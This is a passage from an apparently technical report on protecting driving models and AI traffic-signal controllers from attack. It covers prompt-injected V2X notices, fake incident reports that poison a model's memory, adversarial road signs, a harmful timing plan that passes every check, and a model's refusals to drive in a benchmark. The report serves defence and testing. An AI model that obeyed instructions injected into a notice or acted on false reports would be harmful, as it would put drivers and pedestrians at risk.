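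The fallback therefore needs several options. A car that can no longer rely on its model could slow down and keep to its lane for a few hundred metres until it reaches a suitable place to stop, provided its basic obstacle detection still works. If that has failed too, stopping where it is may be the best option. Designers can mark tunnels and railway crossings on a protected map as places to leave before stopping. The planner should also keep the car from entering a crossing unless there is room for it on the far side, so that a forced stop cannot leave it on the tracks.

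*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a training method that first checks whether holding still is appropriate, and only then teaches the model to do it. This could make the model more cautious, but it does not provide an independent fallback, because an input that corrupts the model's driving might also corrupt its decision to stop.

### End-to-end learning and separate rules

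Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that rules and hand-built interfaces are part of the problem. NVIDIA says a single model avoids "overcomplicated pipelines" and handles real-world situations better. In Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang says Alpamayo is trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". A jointly trained network can use a cue that no engineer thought to pass between stages, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

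Rules can also make driving worse. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues note that a guard that monitors a fixed box ahead of the car brakes needlessly for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would block traffic in most societies. Better rules avoid some of these problems, but every exception makes the guard more complicated and so harder to check. An attacker can also exploit an exception, such as the narrower corridor for evasive manoeuvres.

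The case for a separate guard starts with the limits on what engineers can verify before release. Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* quotes Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on automated vehicles, as saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". In other words, engineers cannot check the parts separately and combine the results. His statement carries some weight because NVIDIA builds such systems, although it also helps NVIDIA sell its safety products.

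Driving experience alone is a poor substitute for these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require starting again. Mobileye, where they work, has a commercial interest in its own rules, but the arithmetic does not depend on that interest. Driving experience is even less useful against attacks, because miles driven before someone designs a road sign that misleads the model provide no evidence about that sign.

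The two approaches can work together, and the strongest arguments for each concern different tasks. A learned driver is better suited to rare and ambiguous scenes, while a few rules can exactly specify the task of keeping the car from hitting an object that a sensor has detected. A guard limited to such rules seems worth adding even if the learned driver is better on average. The driving score did not change in the tests by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, which suggests that a guard can have little adverse effect on driving, at least without an attacker.

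A separate guard also makes updates easier, because developers can retrain the driving model and keep the guard's rules. The evidence that the guard works remains valid only if its inputs stay the same. In the design by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, retraining the network could change the detections and planned path that the guard relies on, so the team would have to test the network and guard together again.

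## Traffic signals, control centres and roadside messages

A guard that keeps a car from hitting anything can't shorten the queue at a junction where a manipulated language model has set the signals badly. But traffic management has some advantages over driving, because signals have long had their own hardware protection and an operator often has minutes to check a model's proposal.

### From a report to a signal plan

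Suppose a lorry breaks down on one approach to a junction. Detectors in the road count fewer vehicles, a driver reports the lorry through a navigation app, and passing cars send V2X messages, which are radio messages between vehicles, roadside units and traffic centres. Software turns this information into text for an LLM. The model may propose new signal timings, a diversion or a public warning. If proposed timings pass their checks, the control centre sends them to the controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lights.

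In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) keep the LLM one step away from the lights. The model reads the time, place and type of an incident and estimates each lane's saturation flow, the rate at which queued vehicles cross the stop line during green. A conventional controller then chooses the next phase, which is a set of movements that have green together. In one version, it chooses the phase with the highest score:

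score = Σ *c* × *w*

The sum covers every movement in the phase. *c* is the saturation flow and *w* is the pressure, for instance the difference between the queues before and after the junction. If the lorry blocks a lane, the model should set that lane's *c* to zero so that the controller doesn't reserve green time for vehicles that cannot move.

Wei and colleagues simulated one junction for an hour. In heavy traffic with a severe accident, the model's adjustments cut the average delay from 306 to 263 seconds, and to 232 seconds when the model could also consult six past incidents.

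The incident report is an obvious target. Wei and colleagues assume that descriptions come from cameras or drivers' apps. If someone falsely reports that an accident has blocked the western lanes, a model that reasons correctly will set their saturation flow to zero. The western queue can then grow without raising any phase's score. A second LLM checks whether the adjustment fits the report, but it cannot verify that the accident happened.

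The system also stores each case for later use, so a false report might affect decisions after the supposed incident is over. Wang and Liu similarly suggest that fabricated reports could teach a traffic-management model false causes and lead to unsafe routing, though they did not test this. A sensible precaution is to act on a public report only after a camera or detector confirms it, and to delete unconfirmed cases from the model's memory.

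Public warnings need the same care. *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (Mahmud, Hajmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMs that scan emergency calls, news and social media to produce emergency warnings. Anyone can post on social media, and ten posts about a flooded tunnel may come from one person.

### Advice and direct control

The risk depends on who or what acts on the model's output. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) describes an LLM tool that helps engineers manage signal plans by chat. Most traffic agencies still use fixed-time control, which repeats stored timings according to the hour and day, so an engineer can inspect a plan before it runs. In the design by Wei and colleagues, individual adjustments need no human approval, but the conventional controller still chooses the phase.

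Other systems give the model direct control of the signals. *LLMLight* (2023) describes an early example and warns that drivers may find the order of its signals unpredictable. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) describes agents that set timings to the second. Both papers treat real-world use as future work, although Mahmud and colleagues say LLMLight has been implemented in the real world.

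In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of real-world use. They trained a three-billion-parameter model first on 3,000 traffic situations with expert-approved actions, then in a simulated network of 16 junctions. They report that it controls ten junctions serving more than 55,000 drivers a day in an unnamed Chinese city. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, the longest fell from 50.3 to 48.1, and staff time fell by about three quarters.

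This goes further than the review by Sabir and colleagues, which found no system in sustained routine use but covers only systems that combine different kinds of evidence. A controller that works from structured text may fall outside its scope. An LLM has therefore probably controlled traffic signals directly, outside simulation, in at least one city. However, the trial is self-reported, and three of the seven authors are affiliated with the technology company PCITECH. Zou and colleagues also say they cannot provide a detailed analysis of instability caused by hallucinations.

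In their incident tests, the model chose the same action as traffic managers in 85% of 200 written examples, compared with 93% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A wrong action in roughly one incident in seven may be tolerable if an operator checks the model's advice, but that rate is high for a system that acts alone.

Traffic-R1 also lets junctions send each other messages in ordinary language, for example about an approaching ambulance. An attacker who manipulates one junction's model could use these messages to influence neighbouring junctions. Limiting the messages to a few set fields, like the fixed form proposed for camera images, would leave no room for instructions.

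### The conflict monitor

Signal cabinets commonly contain a conflict monitor, an electronic unit separate from the controller. It measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a table of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. Engineers often set this table on a physical card inside the cabinet. If two conflicting greens last longer than about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and switches the junction to flashing signals. A technician then usually has to visit the cabinet to reset the monitor.

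If an LLM requests green for crossing streams of traffic, the monitor stops that signal regardless of the software's commands. Like a runtime monitor in a vehicle, it checks the result and does not need the model's reasons for the request. It is much simpler, though, because it needs only voltages and a short table, while a vehicle's monitor has to detect pedestrians.

A conflict monitor checks for conflicting greens, and many units also detect missing or very short yellows. It doesn't measure queues or check whether each approach gets a fair share of green. An attacker might also provoke conflicts on purpose, because the monitor then switches the signals to flashing and the junction carries less traffic. The controller should therefore reject impossible requests itself, with the monitor as a last resort. The cabinet should also be locked, because anyone who can replace the monitor's card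 can change which greens it allows.

### Checks before a plan runs

A separate program should check each plan before the controller uses it. The limits below are examples, and engineers have to set them for each junction.

| Check | Harm it prevents | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | The signal changes before people can react or finish crossing | 15 seconds for vehicles, longer for pedestrians |
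| Clearance time | Vehicles still in the junction meet the next stream | 3 seconds of yellow, then 2 seconds of red for everyone |
| Maximum wait | One approach or crossing never gets green | 120 seconds |
| Emergency priority | A plan blocks a verified request from an emergency vehicle | Serve the request after the normal clearance time |

The pedestrian limit depends on the road's width and on who is crossing. Wei and colleagues use walking speeds of 1.3 m/s for most adults and 0.7 m/s for elderly pedestrians, so a 28-metre crossing takes most adults 22 seconds and elderly pedestrians 40. In one of their tests, 84% of the slow walkers finished crossing during green the first time the model handled this situation, and 99% did the second time. People should not have to wait for a model to gain experience before they can cross safely. A fixed minimum green time or a pedestrian detector can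 give them enough time from the start.

In the same simulations, emergency priority cut the average ambulance delay from 98 seconds to zero in heavy traffic with one of the two controllers. This saving also makes false requests attractive, so the checking program should verify the vehicle's credentials, limit how often the vehicle can request priority, and compare its reported position with data from the junction's detectors.

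### A harmful plan that passes every check

A plan can pass all four checks and still block a road. The capacity of an approach is

*capacity* = *s* × *g* / *C*

where *s* is the saturation flow, *g* the green time and *C* the length of the cycle, the time in which every phase has its turn. Take a single lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour and a 90-second cycle. With 40 seconds of green, its capacity is 1,800 × 40 / 90 = 800 vehicles an hour, which is enough for a demand of 600.

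Now suppose a manipulated model cuts the green to 20 seconds and gives the difference to the side street. Capacity falls to 400 vehicles an hour while 600 arrive, so the queue grows by 200 vehicles an hour. Yet the green still exceeds the minimum, the clearance times are unchanged, and the light is never red for more than 70 seconds. The conflict monitor detects no fault because no unsafe signal has appeared.

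If each queued vehicle takes up 7 metres, the queue reaches a junction 300 metres upstream after about 13 minutes. It can then block drivers who were not going to use the affected road. After an hour, a driver joining the back has 200 vehicles ahead and waits about half an hour. An ambulance in that queue may be too far back for its priority request to help.

The queue remains after the original plan is restored. With a capacity of 800 vehicles an hour and a demand of 600, it shrinks by 200 vehicles an hour, so the queue from an hour of bad timing takes another hour to clear. An attacker could cause delays that last well into the evening by changing the signals briefly before the rush hour.

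### Requirements for the whole network

The checking program therefore needs to compare capacity with demand. If engineers allow an approach to use at most 90% of its capacity, the least green it needs is

*g* = *q* × *C* / (0.9 × *s*)

where *q* is the demand. In the example, this gives 33 seconds, so the program would reject the 20-second plan. It should take *q* from detectors and from past counts for the same hour, because an attacker who reports an empty road could otherwise make the harmful plan look reasonable.

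This rule cannot always hold. In the busiest scenario from Wei and colleagues, the four signal phases together would need green 93% of the time to meet demand. In a 90-second cycle, four yellow periods of 3 seconds leave only 87% for green. At least one queue must then grow, and engineers should identify beforehand which roads have room for it.

A rate limit gives people time to notice a bad plan. For example, the program could let the model change a green period by at most 5 seconds every ten minutes. That alone would still allow the cut from 40 to 20 seconds within an hour, so the program should also limit the total change from the last operator-approved plan, say to 7 seconds. In the example, the green could then never fall below 33 seconds.

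Other checks have to cover several junctions at once. *CoLLMLight* criticises existing LLM controllers for treating each junction separately. A change that shortens one queue can send vehicles into the next junction faster than they can leave it. Similarly, diverting 500 vehicles an hour down a street with spare capacity for 200 creates a new queue that grows by 300 vehicles an hour, even if the model has correctly identified the original accident. Before approving either kind of change, the control centre can test it in a traffic simulator and reject it if a queue would reach another junction, a hospital entrance or a railway crossing.

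The control centre should also limit how many junctions can receive a new plan at once. If five of 200 junctions change first and the program compares their queues with the forecast, a shared mistake affects 2.5% of the network instead of all of it.

Operator approval makes most sense for changes with wide or lasting effects, such as diversions, public warnings and plans outside the pre-approved range. Small adjustments within that range can run automatically. If nobody answers a request for approval, the current plan should continue, since an attacker could otherwise get a change through by waiting until the operator is busy. Each approval should expire, because a diversion that was sensible at noon may block a school route at three.

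### What a signed message proves

In V2X systems, the sender digitally signs a message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted authority. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has changed the message since. To protect drivers' privacy, the certificate may identify the sender only by a pseudonym.

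A signed message can still be false. A car with a faulty sensor can sign a wrong speed, and an attacker who takes over a genuine roadside unit can sign a false lane closure. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies an attacker who controls a single node, observes only one approach to the junction and can inject a limited number of false reports. The targeted controller is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and has no language model, but an LLM controller that relies on the same reports would face the same problem.

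Several signed messages that agree are better evidence than one, though one attacker may hold several identities. Physical measurements are a more independent check. If 20 messages report a standing queue but the detector under that stretch of road records vehicles passing at 50 km/h, the controller should keep its current plan and alert an operator.

Signed messages can also contain text that manipulates a language model. The basic messages that vehicles exchange contain mostly numbers, but hazard notifications, roadside advisories and maintenance notices can include free text. An insider could sign a valid notice that reports a lane closure but also includes an instruction for the model to ignore its other instructions. The signature check would accept the entire message. It is safest to give the model only the fields it needs, such as the lane number and the closing time, and to show any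 remaining text to a person.

### Guarded-V2X

Some services need the text, for instance to summarise notices for operators. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) proposes Guarded-V2X for such services. It runs on roadside units, nearby servers or central computers, after a message arrives and before any system acts on it. It does not control vehicles directly or take part in collision avoidance.

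A message passes through several stages:

1. Fixed rules look for known attack phrases, suspicious characters and forbidden encodings.
2. A classifier with 110 million parameters gives the message a risk score and blocks it if the score is too high.
3. An LLM with 13 billion parameters produces a decision in a fixed format, using only reference documents from a signed collection.
4. Several judges vote on the decision. They see only fields such as the type of action and the risk score, so text in the original message cannot address them directly.

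The system also limits how often the model can use other software. Dewangan and Msahli built a simulated dataset of 20,000 messages, half harmless and half malicious, and kept 2,000 for the final test. The malicious half included direct commands, attacks split over two messages, attempts to misuse software tools, text in other languages and instructions buried in long documents.

At its chosen threshold, the classifier blocked 2.7% of harmless messages and missed 2.0% of attacks. When the researchers applied their attack methods to 500 real roadside advisories, it blocked 3.1% of harmless messages and missed 4.2% of attacks. The complete system accepted none of the 500 two-turn attacks and fewer than 5% of the attacks in any family. An earlier configuration without the judges and final calibration accepted about 57% of direct attacks, so a traffic authority that installed only some of the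 stages might get much less protection.

The benefit over an unguarded model is hard to determine because the paper's comparisons conflict. It reports an acceptance rate of 0.6% for all unguarded models in the two-turn test, but elsewhere reports more than 40% for two of them on what it describes as the same test. If 0.6% is correct, the guard reduced successes from three in 500 to none, which could easily be chance. For direct attacks, the unguarded rate is 100%.

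The classifier's results are also inconsistent. The paper reports a miss rate of 2.4% at a threshold of 0.30 and 2.0% at 0.42, but a lower threshold flags more messages, so it can't miss more attacks on the same data. The layered design remains reasonable, but these inconsistencies weaken the evidence for its exact performance.

Even a 2.7% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a roadside unit receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them malicious. The classifier would catch about ten attacks and block 270 harmless messages, so only one in 28 blocked messages would be an attack. Blocked messages should go to a queue that operators can sort by urgency, because one of the 270 might warn of a real crash.

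Dewangan and Msahli report that the guard's stages take up to 118 milliseconds for 95% of messages, within their limit of 150. Tests with large central models took about 4.1 seconds. That is fast enough for advice about a signal plan, but a car at 50 km/h travels 57 metres in that time. Systems should therefore read urgent hazard warnings from their numeric fields and bypass the language model.

The guard looks for manipulative or disallowed requests, so it can miss a plausible false report. A signed message reporting an accident that did not happen contains no suspicious command, but it may affect traffic as badly as an injected instruction. The control centre therefore still needs detectors, cameras and capacity checks behind the guard.

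### Running the signals without the model

Signal controllers are operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partners from the United States and six other countries. It focuses on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents because they raise more complex safety and security questions than older statistical methods when connected to such equipment.

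A traffic authority can sensibly start with segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the others. The language model should run outside the network that connects the signal controllers. It can receive copies of detector data and send proposals to the checking program, but only that program can send plans to the controllers, under the same principle of least privilege as in a car. An attacker who takes over the model's computer can then propose a bad plan but cannot install it directly.

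Controllers should also store fixed-time plans and return to them if the connection fails or an operator rejects the model's advice. These plans may be inefficient during an unusual incident, but engineers have already checked them. A control centre should be able to switch the model off at one junction without affecting the others, and staff should practise doing so.

The final option is manual operation, in which a police officer travels to the junction and takes over the signals. Wei and colleagues describe this as the usual response to unforeseen incidents, and rightly call it slow and labour-intensive. A city also cannot send an officer to 200 junctions at once. In a widespread failure, most junctions therefore have to run on stored plans, while officers go to the few where a fixed plan would be dangerous.

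### Operators who trust the advice too much

Approval provides little protection if the operator accepts whatever the model proposes. Sabir and colleagues identify this tendency, called automation bias, as a risk for traffic operators. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, CISA's guidance emphasises training staff to interpret AI outputs, solve problems and avoid over-reliance. In the same article, an executive at the security company Darktrace says the guidance also urges caution about basing safety decisions on LLMs.

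Good performance can make over-reliance worse. An operator who has approved 500 sensible plans will probably examine the next one less carefully. The reduction in staff time that Zou and colleagues report is a benefit, but it may also leave operators with less practice at running the junctions themselves. Fluent explanations add to the problem because the model can give a convincing reason for a plan based on a false report.

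The approval screen should therefore show camera images, detector counts and predicted queues before the model's explanation. In the capacity example, the operator would see 600 vehicles an hour arriving on an approach that can serve 400, which is easier to judge than a paragraph about balancing traffic. For a large diversion, the operator could record what they think has happened before seeing the proposal.

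Managers can measure over-reliance by inserting harmful plans into a training simulator. If operators reject only 12 of 20 harmful plans, they miss 40%, and the authority should not count their approval as a strong safeguard. Real incidents may be harder because several alarms can arrive together. Limiting the number of proposals that can wait for approval keeps an attacker from hiding one harmful plan among dozens of trivial ones.

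## Testing and formal verification

A runtime monitor or capacity check protects people only if it works in the finished system, so the team needs evidence of that before release. Each of the usual test methods provides a different part of that evidence. In red-teaming, specialists attack the system as an adversary would.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about road scenes | Whether the model recognises what matters | Whether the vehicle acts on the answer in time |
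| Replay of recorded drives | How the model's output compares with a human driver's | What happens once the model departs from the recording |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors build up into collisions, over many runs | Whether real cameras, brakes and road users behave the same way |
| Track tests | How the real vehicle sees a printed attack and how it brakes | Rare scenes and dense traffic |
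| Red-teaming | That an attack works, and how much effort it takes | Attacks the team did not find |
| Supervised road use | How often the system needs its driver in ordinary traffic | Rare accidents and deliberate attacks |

### Right answers and safe driving

A wrong answer does not necessarily cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 40 metres from an occupied crossing when its model wrongly answers "proceed" for half a second. The car covers 7 metres before it starts braking and another 24 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops about 9 metres short of the crossing. If the model instead correctly answers "yield", but only 20 metres from the crossing, the car brakes at the same rate but too late, and reaches the crossing at about 20 km/h.

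Question benchmarks can also reward guessing. In *DriveAction* (2025), GPT-4o chose the right driving action in 88.84% of cases when it had visual and language information about the scene, and in 81.01% when it had neither. Ordinary driving is repetitive, so a model can probably score well by naming the usual action. The six open-source VLMs tested in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) also made confident decisions without an image, and their answers changed little when the researchers changed the scene.

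A model that makes little use of the image could appear resistant to adversarial patches. For example, one that always answers "brake" would have an attack success rate of zero at a pedestrian crossing. Testers therefore also need scenes in which the right answer is to drive on.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares answers with driving more directly. It put 14,000 questions to 15 open-source VLMs, then had each model drive in 100 simulated scenarios. The correlation between the models' rankings on questions and on driving, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.664 for questions about a single moment, 0.596 for questions that combine several views or times, and 0.418 for predicting what happens next. With only 15 models, the 95% interval for the first figure is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and the last figure is compatible with no relationship.

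Individual models ranked very differently on the questions and in the simulator. ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, came 12th on the questions and 4th in the simulator. The gains from extra training also differed between the two tests. Training one model to predict other road users' behaviour raised its average question score by 7.1 points and its driving score from 0.9 to 4.6. Training on counting road users across cameras and judging their positions raised the question score by only 0.4 points, but the driving score reached 5.2. Better answers can therefore help a model drive, but the gain in question score is a poor guide to the gain in driving score.

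*Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) reports that models that scored higher on questions generally drove more safely in simulation, but only when Alpamayo-R1 was excluded as an outlier. Training Alpamayo-R1 to produce paths had improved its actions but made it worse at general question answering. This exception matters because a carmaker is more likely to use a model trained for driving than a general one.

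In DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues had models drive a real Toyota and asked each one to reflect on its failed attempts. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed their mistakes accurately but drove much the same way on the next attempt.

### From replay to the real car

Replaying a recorded drive tests the model on real scenes, but the recording stays the same whatever the model proposes. If the model steers the car 20 centimetres further left every second, replay puts the car back on the human driver's path at each frame. In a closed-loop test, the car would be 2 metres off course after ten seconds.

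Closed-loop simulators differ in how they update the model's view as it drives. *DriveHierarchy* uses CARLA to render the scene and a second simulator, SUMO, to move the surrounding traffic. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, reconstructs recorded scenes and renders new camera images when the model's path departs from the recorded one. Researchers can also compare models on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA tests described in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Bench2Drive measures how often a model completes its task and gives it a composite driving score.

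Composite scores make it easy to rank models but can hide safety violations. *DriveHierarchy* multiplies scores for route completion, safety and efficiency. A car that stops safely halfway might score 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and one that finishes the route after serious violations might also score 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An attack test should therefore report collisions and rule violations separately.

A simulator also has to resemble reality in the respects that the attack depends on. Fernandez and colleagues tested their patches on one CARLA map. They varied the brightness by up to 10% and shifted the image by up to five pixels while designing the patches, a much narrower range than rain, glare and a dirty lens would produce. They cite earlier findings that weaknesses in simulation reliably transfer to physical systems. This is a good reason to treat a successful simulated attack as a warning, but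 a weaker reason to trust a simulated defence, because an attacker can adjust the printed patch and try again outdoors.

Timing is also easy to get wrong in simulation. During development of DrivingBench, the car moved 2.4 metres while a model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the planned path. A simulator that pauses while the model computes would hide this problem. The model should therefore run on the production computer while simulated time advances at normal speed.

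The team can check the simulator by repeating some of the simulated approaches on a track, with the real car, a printed sign and a dummy pedestrian, and comparing the results. If the real car stops 1.5 metres closer to the crossing than the simulated one, the team should correct the simulator or subtract that distance from every simulated safety margin. Track tests are too slow to replace simulation altogether, since 3,000 runs at 30 a day would take 100 days.

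### An attack test for the example car

The example from the threat analysis, a Level 4 car with a VLM adviser, needs a test that matches its requirements. The team should write down the following choices before the first run so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

| Part of the test | Example choice |
|---|---|
| Threat model | One printed sign of up to one square metre beside the road; full access to the VLM; one month to prepare |
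| Unattacked baseline | The same approaches with no sign, and with an ordinary advertisement of the same size |
| Adaptive attacker | A search against the VLM, input filters, planner and monitor together |
| Repeated runs | 300 crossings that the attackers did not use in preparation, with varied light, speed and pedestrians |
| Measures | Collisions, entries into an occupied crossing, needless stops, hardest braking |
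| System under test | The complete car software, including its monitor and fallback manoeuvre |

The baseline without a sign shows how often the car fails on its own. The ordinary advertisement separates the effect of the malicious content from that of any large object beside the road.

Testers need enough runs to distinguish an attack's effect from chance. Suppose a simulated car has 4 collisions in 100 normal approaches and 10 in 100 attacked ones. The difference is 6 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13, so the attack may have had no effect. With the same collision rates over 500 approaches per condition, the interval narrows to about 3 to 9 points. Using the same pedestrian movements and starting positions in both conditions reduces the uncertainty further.

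Testers should record the VLM's advice as well as the car's motion, because the car may stay out of the crossing either because the VLM gave good advice or because the monitor and planner blocked bad advice. If the VLM wrongly proposes "proceed" in 225 of 300 attacked runs and the car never enters the crossing, the monitor and planner have passed 225 tests. If the VLM makes that mistake only three times, their three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, since a system that fails that often would still pass all three tests about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The test with the VLM's output fixed at "proceed" avoids this problem because the rest of the car must handle bad advice in every run.

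The wording of the instructions can also change the result. GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive Ramabadran and colleagues' car, but they cite an experiment in which it refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Red-teamers should therefore test with the production prompt and software.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the car fails in a share *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at the 95% level:

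*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one test in 20 would finish without a failure. The table also gives the bounds for tests with a few failures.

| Independent runs | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
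| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Even a 0.1% failure rate can be high on a busy road. If 10,000 cars with the same software pass an attacker's sign each day, 3,000 test runs without a failure are still compatible with ten failures a day.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten frames from the same approach are similar, so 300 frames from 30 approaches provide less evidence than 300 frames from 300 approaches. If the correlation between frames within an approach is 0.5, a common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 frames then count as about 55 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Fernandez and colleagues sampled 8 to 12 frames per approach and used a statistical method that allows for this similarity.

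The team must count every planned run. If it discards failures as unusual, or repairs the system after a failure and keeps the earlier clean runs, the bound no longer applies to the system it wants to release.

### Attacks outside the sample

The bound describes the average failure rate for attacks sampled the same way as those in the test, but an attacker has no reason to choose attacks at random.

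If ten of 10,000 possible sign designs always fool a car and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who tries 300 random designs has a 74% chance of missing all ten, because 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The tester would then be correct to claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten designs can fool the car every time.

Running the same 300 designs at more crossings would not help. The team would learn more from a better search, a different group of attackers or a different kind of sign. Its report should therefore give the search method, the number of queries and the hours spent next to the failure rate. A result of "no successful sign after 500 hours by specialists with full access" gives some idea of the effort an attacker would need, but not a probability for future attacks.

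### Miles without an accident

The same calculation works for time or distance. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a period without one puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at three per period. According to Constellation Research, the Mercedes-Benz chief executive, Ola Källenius, said he drove the company's Level 2 system for more than an hour without interruption. If that was a single hour chosen in advance, it is compatible with an average of one interruption every 20 minutes. The drive is even weaker evidence if people mainly report drives that went well.

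Demonstrating a rate below one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day covers that distance in 75 days, but their kilometres can be combined only if all the cars use the same software under similar conditions.

Supervision makes these figures harder to interpret. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the accident record contains only 1% of them. A manufacturer that wants to remove the driver therefore has to count interventions and establish which ones prevented a collision. Neither the accident count nor the intervention count measures resistance to attack.

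### Proofs and counterexamples

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system has a given property for every permitted input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. It needs a precise statement of the property, such as "the car never enters an occupied crossing", and a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. A verification program may then prove the property, find a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or run out of time or memory without an answer.

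For a neural network *f*, the property takes the form

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*)) is true

where *X* is the set of permitted inputs and ψ the condition on the output. In image recognition, *X* is usually a small neighbourhood around a single photograph, with each pixel value allowed to change slightly. The proof then applies to that photograph and its near copies.

Many verifiers calculate limits on a network's output layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next adds the two results. The output is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple method treats the two intermediate results as unrelated, so it can only conclude that the output lies between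 −4 and 4. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though the output never exceeds 2.

This looseness grows with depth. Better methods track how intermediate results depend on each other. If that is not enough, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a unit in the network is active or inactive. Fifty undecided units can require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, the verification problem is NP-complete. In practice, the time complete verifiers need for these networks can grow exponentially with the number of units.

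### How far present methods reach

The largest networks that verifiers handle are much smaller than current driving models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the networks in the field's annual competition. The table compares some of them with NVIDIA's driving models.

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
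| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000–1.7 million |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2 billion |
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion |

The competition figures give the sizes of the test networks, but the tools did not necessarily prove every property of those networks. The tasks for VGG16 ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe two vision transformers that the competition's contributors had deliberately made shallow and narrow, with altered internal calculations. Both classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Alpamayo 1 has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as either.

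Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the verifier's work between two graphics processors and calculated limits for a network with about 1.07 billion weights. That network had a single hidden layer, and the test measured memory use rather than proving a useful property of a driving model. They proved a property of a convolutional image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, or roughly 24 million parameters at four bytes each. The only transformer they handled had about 75,000 parameters. More processors alone will not solve the memory problem. In one case, a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for the verifier's intermediate values.

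Text inputs are also too numerous to test one by one, as the count of five-word signs showed. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states. But the construction covers only one layer, and it needs a table with an entry for every pair of short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

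Even a faster verifier would need a definition of the inputs, and no formula picks out every image that contains a pedestrian. One approach uses a second network to generate images from a few numbers, then proves the property for every image that network can generate. In one competition task of this kind, the generator takes one number for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The proof is useful if real scenes resemble the generated ones, but a scene containing an attacker's poster may not.

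It is not yet feasible to prove that a billion-parameter driving model behaves safely for every image, but researchers can prove narrower claims about vision-language models. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates how far an image can change along one direction described in words before the model's prediction changes. A team could use this kind of result to study the effect of fading light, for instance.

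### Certified resistance to patches

Proofs about adversarial patches are more practical because the attacker may change only one area of the image. *CertMask* (2025) distinguishes clean accuracy, the share of normal images that a model classifies correctly, from certified accuracy, the share for which no permitted patch can change the result. On its larger images, a permitted patch covers 1% to 3% of the pixels and can have any position and content.

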